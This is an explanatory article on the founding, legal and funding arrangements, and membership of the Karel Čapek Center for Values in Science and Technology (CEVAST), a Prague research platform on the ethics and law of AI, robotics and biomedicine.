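# The Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology in Prague: founding, structure and members

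## How the centre was founded in 2018

The Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology (CEVAST) is a research platform in Prague for the ethics and law of artificial intelligence, robotics and biomedicine. Its members keep their posts at their home institutions and work together across disciplines. Four institutions founded the centre in October 2018: the Faculty of Science of Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institutes of Philosophy, State and Law, and Computer Science.

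### The four founding partners

The Czech Academy of Sciences is the country's main public research organisation outside the universities. It employs researchers, unlike some national academies, which mainly honour eminent scholars. Its stated mission is research across the natural, technical and social sciences and the humanities. The Czech National Council, then the Czech legislature, established it in 1992 as successor to the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, according to the encyclopedia article *Czech Academy of Sciences*. It had 54 institutes in March 2026, according to Science|Business' *Czech Academy of Sciences pursues more spin-outs with launch of joint-stock company* (2026). Each institute has its own director and its own council, a body of researchers from inside and outside the institute. Because these councils approve budgets and discuss important contracts, the plan for the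 centre came before institute councils months before anyone signed it.

When the founders announced the centre, they did not assign separate tasks to the four partners, so readers have to infer each partner's contribution from its field.

The Institute of Philosophy brings the centre expertise in ethics and the philosophy of mind and science. Its department of analytic philosophy works in all of these areas, according to the institute's annual report, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti a hospodaření za rok 2018* (Ritter, 2019). Vladimír Havlík, a member of the department, published a paper in 2018 on the "naturalness" of artificial intelligence from an evolutionary perspective. Another unit studies science, technology and society. Much of the rest of the institute works on the history of thought, from antiquity to modern Czech philosophy, which is less relevant to the centre's topics.

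Lawyers at the Institute of State and Law of the Czech Academy of Sciences were already working on new technology before the centre existed. The institute's *News Archive* contains invitations to public colloquia in 2018 on electronic signatures (January), drones (March), online platforms (July) and the taxation of cryptocurrencies (October).

The Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences contributes people who build and analyse the systems in question. Its annual report, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti a hospodaření za rok 2018* (2019), describes its researchers' work in 2018 on making deep neural networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a classifier go wrong. Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist there, compared the computing power of humans and machines in question-answering tests. Other groups modelled the onset of epileptic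 seizures and analysed data on heart disease, so the institute also has some connection to biomedicine.

The fourth partner, the Faculty of Science at Charles University, is outside the Academy. It is one of the university's 17 faculties and covers biology, chemistry, geology and geography, according to the encyclopedia article *Faculty of Science, Charles University*. It is probably in the group because of its biology, since the centre's early topics included the genetic modification of plants and animals and none of the three Academy institutes is a biology institute.

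### From the first plan to the signing

The earliest dated step came on 1 March 2018, when the council of the Institute of State and Law discussed the plan for the centre, according to the institute's annual report for that year.

The council of the Institute of Computer Science discussed a cooperation agreement between all four partners on 13 June. In its annual report, the institute describes this as an agreement leading to the founding of the Karel Čapek Center, but staff wrote the report in May 2019, so the partners may not yet have chosen the name in June. The entry records no vote on the agreement, although the council formally approved other items at the same session. The council next met on 12 November, a month after the signing.

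On Friday, 12 October 2018, the directors of the three institutes and the dean of the Faculty of Science signed an "Agreement of Mutual Collaboration" at a ceremony. The Karel Čapek Center treats the signing as its formal founding. Published accounts identify the signatories only by office, but three of them can be named. Ondřej Ševeček had begun a new term as director of the Institute of Philosophy on 1 October. Emil Pelikán had headed the Institute of Computer Science since June 2017. The dean was Jiří Zima, an analytical chemist who held the office from 2016 to 2024, according to a curriculum vitae on the Charles University website.

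The Institute of State and Law reports on its English news page that the dean of the "Faculty of Cell Biology" signed for Charles University at the ceremony. The centre, the Academy and the Institute of Computer Science all name the Faculty of Science, so "Cell Biology" is almost certainly a translation error.

Eva Zažímalová, a plant scientist and the Academy's president, attended the ceremony. (The English texts call her "Director" and "Chairman", but her office was president.) Her presence suggests that the Academy's leadership supported the project, although she was not a signatory. The Institute of State and Law reported that she commented on the new platform but did not quote her, and the centre's own press release has no statement from her either. A video report, which the centre listed among its links in January 2019, shows the ceremony.

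The press release came out on 14 October, two days after the signing. On 18 October the director of the Institute of State and Law reported the founding to its council, which had discussed the plan seven and a half months earlier.

### The reasons for a new centre

In the press release, the founders argued that ethical and legal thinking often fails to keep up with technology. They cited the sequencing of human, animal and plant genomes, the prospect of human enhancement (using medicine or technology to raise the abilities of healthy people), automation, attempts to create artificial intelligence and superintelligence, and the spread of robots into all spheres of life. They granted that science and technology can deepen our understanding of the world and greatly improve the quality of life, but warned that technology "can easily escape our control and endanger humanity", along with life on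 Earth in general. They therefore saw a need for philosophers to examine technology's social and ethical effects.

This argument is broad, and the evidence for it is thin. The founders appealed to the lessons of history without naming a case in which ethics or law had come too late. The Czech Academy of Sciences (2018) was somewhat more concrete when it introduced the centre in its magazine. It listed self-driving vehicles, care robots in homes for the elderly, autonomous weapons, genetic changes to human beings, the enhancement of bodies and brains, and the use of stem cells. In the Academy's view, all of these were unthinkable a few decades ago and call for new work in ethics. But the list does not show that existing ethics or law had failed to deal with them.

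The partners had worried about this before. Around the start of 2018, before its council first discussed the centre, the Institute of State and Law had invited young legal scholars and students to contribute to a collective book, *Challenges of the 21st Century: Is Law Keeping Up With Science?* Ševeček, the director of the Institute of Philosophy, gave a more administrative reason for the centre in the foreword to the annual report that Ritter compiled, presenting it as an example of the institute's support for interdisciplinary and topical research.

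The press release also claimed that the Czech Republic had previously had no interdisciplinary centre that studied the values involved in science and technology and offered practical solutions as well as theory. This is plausible if read narrowly. The Institute of Philosophy had a unit for science, technology and society, and the Institute of State and Law had held colloquia on drones and online platforms, but each belonged to a single institute. The centre was new in bringing philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and natural scientists into one group.

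A later text by the Karel Čapek Center, on how Czech universities train specialists in ethics, supports the claim better. The Center counted only one doctoral programme in applied ethics in the country, at Charles University's Faculty of Humanities, and that programme dealt almost entirely with medical ethics. The doctoral programmes in bioethics, at Charles University's First Faculty of Medicine and the medical faculty in Brno, also produced mainly bioethicists and medical ethicists. As a result, very few people in the country were trained to work on the ethics of artificial intelligence.

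The count of doctoral programmes is a firmer argument than the appeal to history because others can check it. It also implies that the gap was uneven. The country trained people in medical ethics and bioethics, so the shortage the centre described was much more in artificial intelligence and related technologies than in biomedicine, although the centre also took on biomedicine.

The press release described the centre's tasks in equally broad terms. Its members were to research ethical and legal issues in biomedicine, artificial intelligence and robotics, collaborate with scholars abroad, and look for practical answers to the problems they studied. They were also to explain the subject to the public and work with the media. The founders announced no deadlines, planned publications or measures of success for these tasks.

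### Who founded the centre

Accounts differ on who founded the centre. In the press release, the three institutes and the faculty "joined forces" on equal terms. According to the Institute of State and Law's annual report for 2018, that institute set up the centre and the other partners take part in it. *CEVAST is a new hope for technology ethics, says Forbes magazine* (Pohl and Růžičková, 2019), from the Academy's media department, calls the philosophers David Černý and Tomáš Hříbek the centre's co-founders.

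The press release gives the more accurate account of the centre's founding as an institution, since the heads of four institutions signed the founding agreement. The other partners described the event in the same way. The Institute of Computer Science recorded an agreement between all four, and Ševeček wrote of a joint research platform of several Academy institutes and Charles University. The centre has since continued to describe itself this way. Its press release of January 2019, *Centrum Karla Čapka pro studium hodnot ve vědě a technice* (2019), introduced it as a joint project of the three institutes and the faculty, and its home page lists all four. Even Pohl and Růžičková, whose article names two co-founders, attribute the centre's establishment to a "mutual effort" of the four institutions.

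The Institute of State and Law is therefore alone in its version, but it may have had some grounds for it. Its council is the first on record to have discussed the plan, about three and a half months before the council of the Institute of Computer Science considered the agreement. The press release also lists it first among the partners, but the order means little, since the home page lists the Institute of Philosophy first. Perhaps the idea, or much of the preparatory work, came from the law institute. The institute also had some reason to emphasise its own part in an annual report, which is meant to account for its achievements. Even so, the centre rests on a four-way agreement, so the institute would not be its sole founder.

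Černý and Hříbek are founders in the sense that they were among the scholars who started the centre's work. They also spoke for it in the *Forbes* interview that Pohl and Růžičková reported. Neither was a party to the agreement, which directors and a dean signed on behalf of their institutions. In its January 2019 release, the Karel Čapek Center described Hříbek more modestly as "one of its founding members", which allows for other founders.

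### The choice of name

The centre's Czech name is *Centrum Karla Čapka pro studium hodnot ve vědě a technice*, literally the Karel Čapek Centre for the Study of Values in Science and Technology. The abbreviation CEVAST comes from its English name.

The Karel Čapek Center is named after the Czech writer whose play *R.U.R.* (1920), about an uprising of artificial labourers, introduced the word "robot". That would be reason enough for a Prague centre on the ethics of robotics to use his name. On its website, the centre adds that Čapek also wrote about medical, biological and nuclear challenges to humanity, themes it sees as closely matching its own interests. Its interests include machine ethics, the social and political effects of automation, and questions in bioethics such as transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits.

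Čapek explored these subjects through fiction and was rather sceptical about science and technology. The Karel Čapek Center pays tribute to him but notes that "we do not share his medium or attitude". In its magazine, the Czech Academy of Sciences instead presented him as a fitting patron because he warned that science and technology become dangerous when values are not cultivated alongside them.

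The centre may be closer to Čapek than its reservation suggests. Its founders warned in the press release of technology that escapes human control and endangers humanity, and an uprising of artificial workers is one version of that danger. They added some confidence that ethicists and lawyers, working with scientists, could find practical answers in time.

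## How the centre is organised and funded

The October 2018 agreement linked four institutions but almost certainly did not create a separate legal entity. There is no public sign that the centre has legal personality, which would let it employ people, sign contracts and hold money in its own name. Its partners do these things instead.

### The partners' legal form

The three Academy institutes are public research institutions under Act 341/2005. Each is a legal person with its own staff and budget, and the Academy is its founder. The Institute of State and Law (Ústav státu a práva AV ČR) took this form on 1 January 2007, according to its organisational rules (*Organizační řád*). Before that it was a state-subsidised organisation. The Faculty of Science is part of Charles University, not a public research institution.

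Under the same rules, the director acts for the institute in all matters and the council sets the direction of research. A supervisory board oversees property and finances, and the institute needs the board's written consent before founding another legal entity. The partners announced only an agreement. They could perhaps have set up the centre as a separate legal entity, but that would have been much more involved.

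The Institute of State and Law's annual report for 2023, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti a hospodaření za rok 2023* (2024), describes an amendment to the act that took effect in January 2024. The amendment moved the approval of budgets and annual reports from the council to the supervisory board, and the selection of directors from the council to the Academy. If one of the institutes wanted to give the centre a budget today, its supervisory board would have to approve it.

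Pohl and Růžičková wrote in 2019 that the centre had been formed "under the Czech Academy of Sciences". Most of its partners do belong to the Academy, but the Academy is the legal founder of those institutes, not of the centre.

### From platform to informal team

The best evidence of the centre's status comes from the Institute of State and Law, which has changed its description of the centre several times. The institute called it an "interdisciplinary platform" on its news page in 2018 and used a similar phrase in its annual report for that year. In the report, it also explained that its departments mainly handle employment, while individual researchers, teams and platforms that cut across the departments do the research, so a platform without its own staff was not unusual there.

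The institute also has a more formal category, the research unit. The director creates a unit with the council's consent, through a written measure that names its head, staff, aims, founding date and term. Each unit has a seat on the institute's Scientific Council, which advises on research strategy. In January 2019, three months after the signing, the institute added a unit for the law of research and innovation, bringing its list to four. The list did not include the Karel Čapek Center.

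CICeRo, the Centre for Innovations and Cyberlaw Research, also began as a platform at the institute. It works on the law of artificial intelligence and data.

| Date | The Karel Čapek Center | CICeRo |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Research platform | Research platform |
| January 2019 | Not on the list of formal units | Not on the list of formal units |
| 2020 | "Research unit" | "Research unit" |
| 2023 | Informal project team | Both formal unit and informal project team |
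| 2024 | Informal project team | Formal unit |
| 2025 | Informal project team | Formal unit |

The institute's annual report for 2020, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti a hospodaření za rok 2020* (2021), is unusual in counting the centre among the institute's seven research units. The 2023 list also has seven units, and differs only in having a new centre for labour law in place of the Karel Čapek Center. The institute may have made the centre a formal unit and later dissolved it, but loose wording in the 2020 report is more likely, because the later lists are restricted to units set up under the relevant article of the organisational rules and the 2020 list is not.

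Unlike CICeRo, the centre did not become a formal unit. In its report for 2024, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti a hospodaření za rok 2024* (2025), the institute gives the centre as the only example of its "informally operating project teams". It does the same in its newest report, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti a hospodaření za rok 2025* (2026), although it again calls the centre a research unit in a passage on private law.

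The newest report is weak evidence that the centre is still active. In it, the institute states that the other three partners take part in the centre's work, but it has used the same wording since at least the 2020 report, and staff may have carried it over.

It is unclear who runs the Karel Čapek Center, whose description of itself names no director, board, staff or funder. The text of the 2018 agreement does not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the partners planned a joint board, how they meant to share costs, or how one of them could leave. The centre held at least one early event, a small workshop in June 2019, in rooms on the seventh floor of the Institute of State and Law.

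The partners do have some contact at a higher level. Ondřej Ševeček, who signed the agreement for the Institute of Philosophy, was still an external member of the law institute's council in 2025. Pavel Baran, also of the Institute of Philosophy, chaired the law institute's supervisory board from January 2020 to January 2025. Both positions concern the law institute as a whole, so they do not serve the function of a board for the centre.

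### What this means for one researcher

The philosopher David Černý, one of the scholars who started the centre's work, chaired a commission on the ethics of automated vehicles for the Ministry of Transport in 2021. The Transport Research Centre's *Final report Ethics Commission* (2021) lists him under the Institute of State and Law. The programme of a Prague conference in June 2025, *Konference Autonomní doprava v mezioborové perspektivě* (2025), lists him under the Institute of Computer Science. He seems to have moved from one founding partner to another. Such a move need not affect his membership, since both institutes belong to the centre and neither post was at the centre itself.

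Each researcher's employer pays their salary and directs their work. At the Institute of State and Law, employees answer to the head of their department or, for a research unit's tasks, to the head of that unit. An informal team has no such head, so the centre's coordinator there has no formal authority over its members. The arrangement is workable because the rules allow a researcher to belong to several teams at once. The director can also place the members of a project team under a chosen employee, but there is no sign that any director has done this for the centre.

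The centre's website describes Juraj Hvorecký as a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy. Daniel Novotný works at the University of South Bohemia, which is not a founding partner. In his online profile, he calls himself an "associate" of the centre and of two research centres abroad.

Official records also credit the employer for results. The Karel Čapek Center presents *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Oxford University Press, 2022) as the work of its members. An entry in the state research database, Starfos (2022), matches the book by year and description and carries the identification number of the Institute of State and Law. The entry links the book to a project called "Ethics of autonomous vehicles" and to institutional support, the regular state funding for a research organisation's long-term development. Both accounts can be right, but the database entry matters more to the partners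 because the Czech government evaluates research organisations partly on the results they submit.

Czech copyright law generally lets an employer exercise the economic rights to works that employees create as part of their job. If the partner institutions employ the centre's members, the centre would own nothing the members produce. Yet the copyright notice on its "Century of Robots" website, *Století robotů* (2021), names the centre. If the centre has no legal personality, the notice cannot make it the owner, and the rights presumably belong to the authors or the partner institutions.

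### Money from Strategy AV21

Strategy AV21 is the Academy's set of research programmes on problems of public interest, and it funds work across several institutes. The Academy Assembly adopted its basic framework in December 2014, according to the Academy's Institute of Information Theory and Automation (UTIA). The Academy's leadership and institute directors agree on the programmes, which run for a fixed number of years and are open to universities, companies, public authorities and foreign groups.

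Within a programme, institutes propose smaller activities, each with a researcher in charge. In 2025 the Institute of State and Law submitted 17 such proposals to seven programmes. This arrangement suits a body like the centre because one institute can take responsibility for an activity and colleagues from the other partners, including the Faculty of Science, can join in without anyone having to found a new organisation.

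Three pieces of evidence connect the centre to this money. The law institute's reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 place the centre among teams that work under Strategy AV21. The strategy's logo also appears beside the names of the four partners at the foot of the "Century of Robots" website. The most direct evidence comes from another Prague centre, the Center for Environmental and Technology Ethics – Prague (CETE-P). In announcing its first annual Karel Čapek lecture in technology ethics, by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, CETE-P (2025) credited the funding to both Strategy AV21 and CEVAST.

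None of this evidence includes an amount or a programme name. The lecture credit suggests that someone could spend money in the centre's name in 2025. The centre probably cannot hold money itself, so the most likely explanation is that a partner institute administered an AV21 allocation for it.

CICeRo's funding is much better documented than the centre's. According to the law institute's 2018 report, CICeRo won support under the AV21 programme "Hopes and Risks of the Digital Age", which UTIA led from 2015 to 2021. The Institute of Computer Science also took part in that programme, so the centre could have had some share in it, but no available source shows that it did.

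In the report for 2025, the law institute describes its activities under four AV21 programmes. The activity closest to the centre's interests, under "Breakthrough Technologies of the Future", covers law and public policy on data, artificial intelligence and quantum technology. Alžběta Solarczyk Krausová, who works on innovation and cyberlaw, leads it. In 2025 it included an international conference, a workshop for officials on applying the EU's AI Act, and another on the law of quantum technologies. The institute does not connect any of its AV21 activities with the Karel Čapek Center.

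The law institute labels the centre an AV21 team but reports no AV21 work by it. The work may have ended, at least there, while the label stayed in use. Or another partner may now manage the centre's share. The Vallor lecture fits the second explanation better, because CETE-P belongs to the Institute of Philosophy.

### Project grants and the missing budget

The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic, which funds applied research, put CZK 4.5 million into a joint project on the ethics of autonomous vehicles, according to the trade paper Technický týdeník. This is the clearest funding figure connected with the centre's subject. The project team, from the University of South Bohemia, the Academy and Charles University, aimed to produce an ethical analysis that developers could use in the vehicles' control software. The project appears to be the one that Starfos links to the Oxford volume.

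The grant, which several institutions shared, was equal to about a tenth of the CZK 43.7 million that the Institute of State and Law planned to spend in 2020. The grant was substantial for work in philosophy and law, but it was not the centre's money.

Later funding also went to other institutions rather than to the centre. From 2023 to 2025 the Technology Agency supported a project, led by the Czech Technical University in Prague, on whether automated vehicles behave ethically and lawfully in mixed traffic. The Institute of Philosophy describes the project on its page *Evaluating the behaviour of automated vehicles*. Hvorecký took part for the Institute of Philosophy and Černý for the Institute of Computer Science, both founding partners of the centre, but the centre itself was not a party. The Ministry of Transport's subsidy for the ethics commission went to the Transport Research Centre,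 although Černý chaired the commission.

The centre's budget does not seem to be public. The Institute of State and Law attributed the size of its 2020 budget partly to Academy subsidies for its research-law centre and an Academy award that supported its climate-law centre, but it did not mention the Karel Čapek Center. This omission makes a large regular subsidy from the institute unlikely, though the centre may have received sums too small to mention.

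The centre's lack of a budget matters more in the Czech Republic than it might elsewhere. In 2024 the law institute's council repeatedly discussed how heavily Czech research organisations depend on project grants, compared with leading institutions in Germany and Austria, which receive more stable institutional support. A platform that cannot apply for grants depends on its members to win them, and the members must then do the work promised in each grant, whether or not it suits the centre.

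### CETE-P, the funded neighbour

CETE-P, which is organised differently, is based at the Institute of Philosophy and has a grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme (agreement no. 101086898). The grant pays for an ERA Chair, held by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, under an EU scheme that helps institutions recruit a leading researcher to build up a field. *Erforschung ethischer Fragen im Zusammenhang mit Umwelt und Technologien* (CORDIS), the project's entry in the EU's project database, also lists changes to the institute's personnel policy, research management and support for grant applications among the project's aims.

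The applicants justified CETE-P much as the founders had justified the Karel Čapek Center. They stated that there was "no comparable research program in the Czech Republic", and the database summary adds that this was the case "until recently". But the call for proposals dates from 2022, about four years after the Institute of Philosophy, which hosts CETE-P, had helped to found the Karel Čapek Center.

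Read broadly, the claim is wrong, because the country already had a group working on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics, and its members were publishing internationally. A narrower reading is easier to defend. CETE-P combines the ethics of technology with environmental ethics, which was not among the areas the Karel Čapek Center announced at its founding. The applicants were also comparing the country with places that had newly founded research centres, and an informal platform without known posts or a budget is not quite equivalent to a research centre. Even so, it would have been more accurate to mention the platform and explain what it lacked.

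CETE-P has a named leader, money tied to an agreed plan, and the ability to create jobs. These features, rather than legal personality, probably distinguish it from the Karel Čapek Center, because CETE-P is part of the Institute of Philosophy, which is the natural party to the grant. The Karel Čapek Center advertised one of the CETE-P jobs on its news page, a post in environmental ethics for a researcher who would also study for a doctorate at the University of Pardubice.

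The two centres cooperate more than they compete. Coeckelbergh and Christoph Lütge, a scholar of business and technology ethics in Munich, are both external members of the Karel Čapek Center. CETE-P organised a lecture by Lütge in partnership with the centre, and it named its annual lecture after Čapek. The funding credit for that lecture is slightly surprising, since it means that CETE-P, which has the EU grant, drew on the Karel Čapek Center, which has no visible budget. The EU grant may not have covered the event, or the organisers may have wanted to use AV21 money for a public lecture.

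A centre that relies on dedicated funding may have to shrink when that funding ends. In 2025 the law institute's climate-law centre had to reduce its staff and working hours for part of the year because its main project had ended without a direct successor. It also held fewer events and sent fewer people to conferences abroad, and it began to grow again only when a new grant started in September. The Karel Čapek Center has no known posts to lose in this way, which may help explain why it has remained in the institute's reports for so long.

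## Who the members are

The centre had 16 internal and 26 external members on 10 March 2026, according to *Internal Members*, the membership list on CEVAST's website. Most internal members are researchers in the Czech Republic and most external members are scholars abroad, but where a person works does not strictly determine which group they belong to.

### Internal members

| Field | Member | Home institution |
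|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | David Černý | Institute of State and Law; Institute of Computer Science |
| Philosophy | Tomáš Hříbek, Juraj Hvorecký | Institute of Philosophy |
| Philosophy | Daniel Novotný | University of South Bohemia |
| Philosophy | Michal Trčka | Technical University of Liberec |
| Law | Adam Doležal | Institute of State and Law |
| Law | Monika Mareková | Czech Academy of Sciences, institute not stated |
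| Law | Linda Kolaříková | Private legal practice |
| Computer science and modelling | Jaroslav Hlinka, Emil Pelikán, Zdeněk Valenta, Jiří Wiedermann | Institute of Computer Science |
| Evolutionary biology | Jaroslav Flegr | Faculty of Science |
| Experimental philosophy | Robin Kopecký, Michaela Jirout Košová | Doctorates from the Faculty of Science; present employers unclear |
| Management | David Anthony Procházka | Prague University of Economics and Business |

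According to their biographies, nine of the 16 members have a post at a founding partner. Five, including Černý, work at the Institute of Computer Science, the most of any partner. Černý also works at the Institute of State and Law. Only two members work at the Institute of Philosophy, which is surprisingly few for a centre devoted mainly to ethics.

The four computer scientists and modellers have all held senior offices at their institute. According to their biographies, Pelikán is its director, Wiedermann and Valenta are deputy directors, and Hlinka chairs its council. Except for Wiedermann's, their research is not closely related to the centre's topics. Hlinka analyses complex systems, mainly the human brain, and Valenta is a statistician who studied medical statistics. Some may have joined to show the institute's support for the centre rather than to work on ethics.

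The members with ties to the Faculty of Science work on evolution and experimental philosophy rather than the genetic modification of plants and animals, one of the centre's early topics. Flegr is a professor of evolutionary biology who also does research in evolutionary psychology and heads the faculty's review board. Kopecký and Jirout Košová practise experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to find out how people judge philosophical cases. Kopecký has studied the moral intuitions of adults and children, and Jirout Košová studies intuitions about future technologies.

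This work meets a need that the centre identified in a policy paper from its first months. *Etická pravidla regulace AI* ("Ethical Rules for the Regulation of AI") argued that turning broad principles into rules for everyday situations would probably require thorough research into people's moral intuitions. The faculty therefore seems to contribute the study of moral judgement more than biology as such.

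Among the lawyers, only Adam Doležal has a clear post at the Institute of State and Law, where he specialises in medical law. According to her biography on CEVAST's website, Monika Mareková works "at the Czech Academy of Sciences" on liability for damage caused by autonomous vehicles. She is presumably based at the same institute.

Members need not have an academic employer. Kolaříková, for example, joined Sedlakova Legal, a law firm that works for technology companies and start-ups, in March 2021. The firm's notice on EPRAVO.CZ, *Sedlakova Legal posiluje svůj tým, do advokátní kanceláře nastupuje Linda Kolaříková* (2021), describes her as then active at the centre and as an invited member of the state's ethics commission on automated vehicles. Novotný, at the University of South Bohemia, reports in his PhilPeople profile that he also sits on national ethics committees for bioethics, transport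 and AI.

### David Černý

Černý is a philosopher who works for two of the center's founding partners. The Institute of Computer Science (2025) described him in June 2025 as a researcher both there and at the Institute of State and Law, and the law institute still had a staff page for him in July 2026. So the different affiliations he gave in 2021 and 2025 do not mean that he moved between the institutes.

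David Černý came to AI from medical ethics. According to his staff page at the Institute of State and Law, he has a doctorate from the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas in Rome and a PhD from Charles University's First Faculty of Medicine. His career suggests that moving from medical ethics to the ethics of AI was easier than the centre implied, at least for someone with a broad training in philosophy.

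Černý's five books in Czech deal with abortion, animal rights, stem cell research, death and dying, and the principle of double effect, according to the Institute of State and Law's *The Research Unit for Medical law and Bioethics*. The principle holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. He also defended it in an English book for Routledge. A specialist in this principle would naturally take an interest in autonomous vehicles, whose designers have to consider crashes in which every option harms someone.

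According to his Young Academy of Europe profile, he now works on just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when and how it is right to fight, and in particular on the use of autonomous military robots. The music festival Colours of Ostrava advertised him as a speaker on the same subject for 2026.

Černý is probably the centre's most visible member in the Czech Republic. He appears regularly on Czech Television and Czech Radio and writes for newspapers. In 2025 the Academy gave him its medal for popularising science, and the Institute of Computer Science mentioned his membership of the centre when it announced the award. He teaches bioethics and medical ethics at Masaryk University's medical faculty in Brno, and supervises doctoral students there and at Charles University's Faculty of Humanities.

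Černý led a Strategy AV21 project called "Contemporary Ethics" and took part in another on free will and responsibility. Adam Doležal, also a member of the centre, worked on both. His staff page at the Institute of State and Law lists them under the AV21 programme "Effective Public Policies and Contemporary Society". The institute does not connect either project with the centre, and the projects may be older than it.

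### Tomáš Hříbek

Hříbek is a senior researcher at the Institute of Philosophy and heads its Department of Applied Philosophy and Ethics, according to his CETE-P profile in September 2026. At CETE-P he leads the research excellence part of the EU project. He has a master's degree from Bowling Green State University in Ohio and a 2006 doctorate from the University of Minnesota, according to his CEVAST biography.

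He started in the philosophy of mind. His first book, *Metafyzika antiindividualismu* (2008), is about psychological externalism, the view that what a person is thinking depends partly on things outside that person's head. His second, published in 2017, is about the place of phenomenal consciousness, or what it feels like to have an experience, in a material world. Both topics are relevant to whether a machine could think or feel, although he wrote the books before the centre existed.

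Hříbek moved to practical ethics in his third book, *Obrana asistované smrti* (2021), which defends euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide. Like Černý, he writes about both medicine and technology. The two also edited the Oxford volume on autonomous vehicles with Ryan Jenkins, an American philosopher who is an external member. Hříbek teaches at several colleges in Prague, including Charles University, the Anglo-American University and the Academy of Fine Arts, where he teaches aesthetics.

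### Jiří Wiedermann

Wiedermann is a theoretical computer scientist. He directed the Institute of Computer Science from 2000 to 2012 and became its deputy director in 2017, according to CEVAST's page on him. He no longer seems to hold a management post. In November 2026, his staff page at the institute listed him as a senior scientist in the department of statistical modelling and artificial intelligence.

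He has published two monographs and more than 150 papers. Much of his work is on non-standard models of computation and on computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. He was vice-president of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science in the 1990s. He joined the Learned Society, a Czech body of distinguished scholars, in 2003 and became a full professor at Charles University's Faculty of Mathematics and Physics in 2004.

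In 2012 he published "A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence" in the journal *Cognitive Computation*, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' bibliography, *Soupis publikovanych praci*. The paper argues against superintelligence using computability theory, which deals with what computers can and cannot calculate in principle. Six years later, the centre's founders named attempts to create superintelligence among their reasons for concern.

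The same bibliography suggests that the centre gained some external members through contacts Wiedermann already had. By 2013 he had written several papers with Jan van Leeuwen, a computer scientist at Utrecht University. One of them appeared in the proceedings of a symposium in Exeter, co-edited by an "M. Bishop", probably J. Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London. Van Leeuwen and J. Mark Bishop are now both external members.

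### External members

The 26 external members work in 14 countries. Six are in the United States, three each in Britain, Italy and the Czech Republic, and two in Slovakia. Australia, Austria, Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Thailand have one each.

About 15 of them are philosophers or ethicists. Mark Coeckelbergh works in Vienna on the philosophy of media and technology. Patrick Lin directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, where Jenkins also teaches. Christoph Lütge became director of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich in 2019, and Susan Schneider directs the Center for the Future at Florida Atlantic University. Four others are computer scientists, three are lawyers, and two do research in psychology or cognitive science. The remaining two are a lecturer in new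 media and a researcher who studies how to regenerate the nervous system.

Mária Bieliková, a professor of software at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava, is one of the centre's computer scientists. She belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in 2018. The centre proposed that group's draft guidelines in its early policy paper as the starting point for a Czech debate on the ethics of AI.

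Several external members work on military technology, a subject the internal members' biographies do not mention. Kate Devitt has worked on social and ethical robotics for Australian defence research, and Ivan Koniar, in Slovakia, writes on responsibility for lethal autonomous weapons. Others share the interest in moral psychology, such as Michael Laakasuo in Helsinki, who leads a project called Moralities of Intelligent Machines.

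It is unclear what external membership involves. CEVAST's *About* covers the centre's name and research interests but not membership, and the centre does not appear to have published any rules on admission, duties or length of membership. Lin, at least, joined by agreement. At the end of the undated *An Interview with Prof. Patrick Lin*, Černý said he was happy that Lin had "agreed to become part of our team".

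Other cases suggest that external members are mainly people the centre has worked with or invited to speak. Derek Leben and Rebecca Davnall lectured at a small CEVAST workshop in June 2019 (CEVAST, 2019). Schneider and Coeckelbergh were the keynote speakers at a workshop on AI and the mind that CEVAST advertised. Jenkins co-edited a book. There is no sign that external members have specific duties to the centre or a say in running it.

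Some external members hold posts at the centre's founding partners. At the Institute of State and Law, Tomáš Doležal heads the unit that works on bioethics and medical law, to which two internal members, Adam Doležal and Černý, belong. According to his staff page at the institute, he also chairs the Council of Europe's committee on human rights in biomedicine and health. Coeckelbergh holds the ERA Chair at the Institute of Philosophy, another founding partner.

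Coeckelbergh's listing as an external member is easy to explain because he was already based in Vienna when he took up the Prague chair. It is less clear why Tomáš Doležal is listed as external. He may have wanted a looser connection than his colleagues, or whoever compiled the list may have put him in the wrong group. The centre's internal members include people from Liberec and South Bohemia, so "internal" probably means close to the group in Prague rather than employed by one of its four partners.

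### How current the list is

The copy of the list dates from March 2026, but many of the biographies are much older. Pelikán's still lists him as director of the Institute of Computer Science, while the institute's *Institute Organigram* from November 2026 names Petr Cintula. Valenta's still lists him as head of the department of statistical modelling, which now has a different name and is headed by Jan Kalina. CEVAST's *Zdeněk Valenta*, a longer biography, includes a vice-presidency for 2019–20 among his current offices. CEVAST's *Adam Doležal* describes Doležal as still completing a PhD that his institute records as finished. Kopecký appears as a graduate of the Faculty of Science, and CETE-P describes his research post there as a previous one.

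Yet someone has updated parts of the list. The entries for Hříbek, Hvorecký and Coeckelbergh include their roles at CETE-P or in its EU-funded chair, which did not exist when the centre began. Schneider's entry gives her post in Florida, although she was at the University of Connecticut when the centre announced her as a keynote speaker. The updated entries seem to be mainly those of people who are close to the Institute of Philosophy or well known abroad.

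The list is therefore good evidence that these 42 people agreed at some point to be associated with the centre, but weaker evidence that they still take part. It gives no joining dates and doesn't distinguish active members from those who stopped taking part years ago. The evidence is stronger for Černý and Hříbek, whose employers or projects have confirmed their membership since 2025.

### The *Forbes* interview

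Lin, a member of the centre, interviewed Černý and Hříbek for "Technology Ethics in Central Europe: A New Hope in Prague", which *Forbes* published on 9 September 2019. The article is the centre's best-known piece of publicity. Lin began by saying that language barriers make countries differ in how concerned they are about new technology, and so in how ready they are for it.

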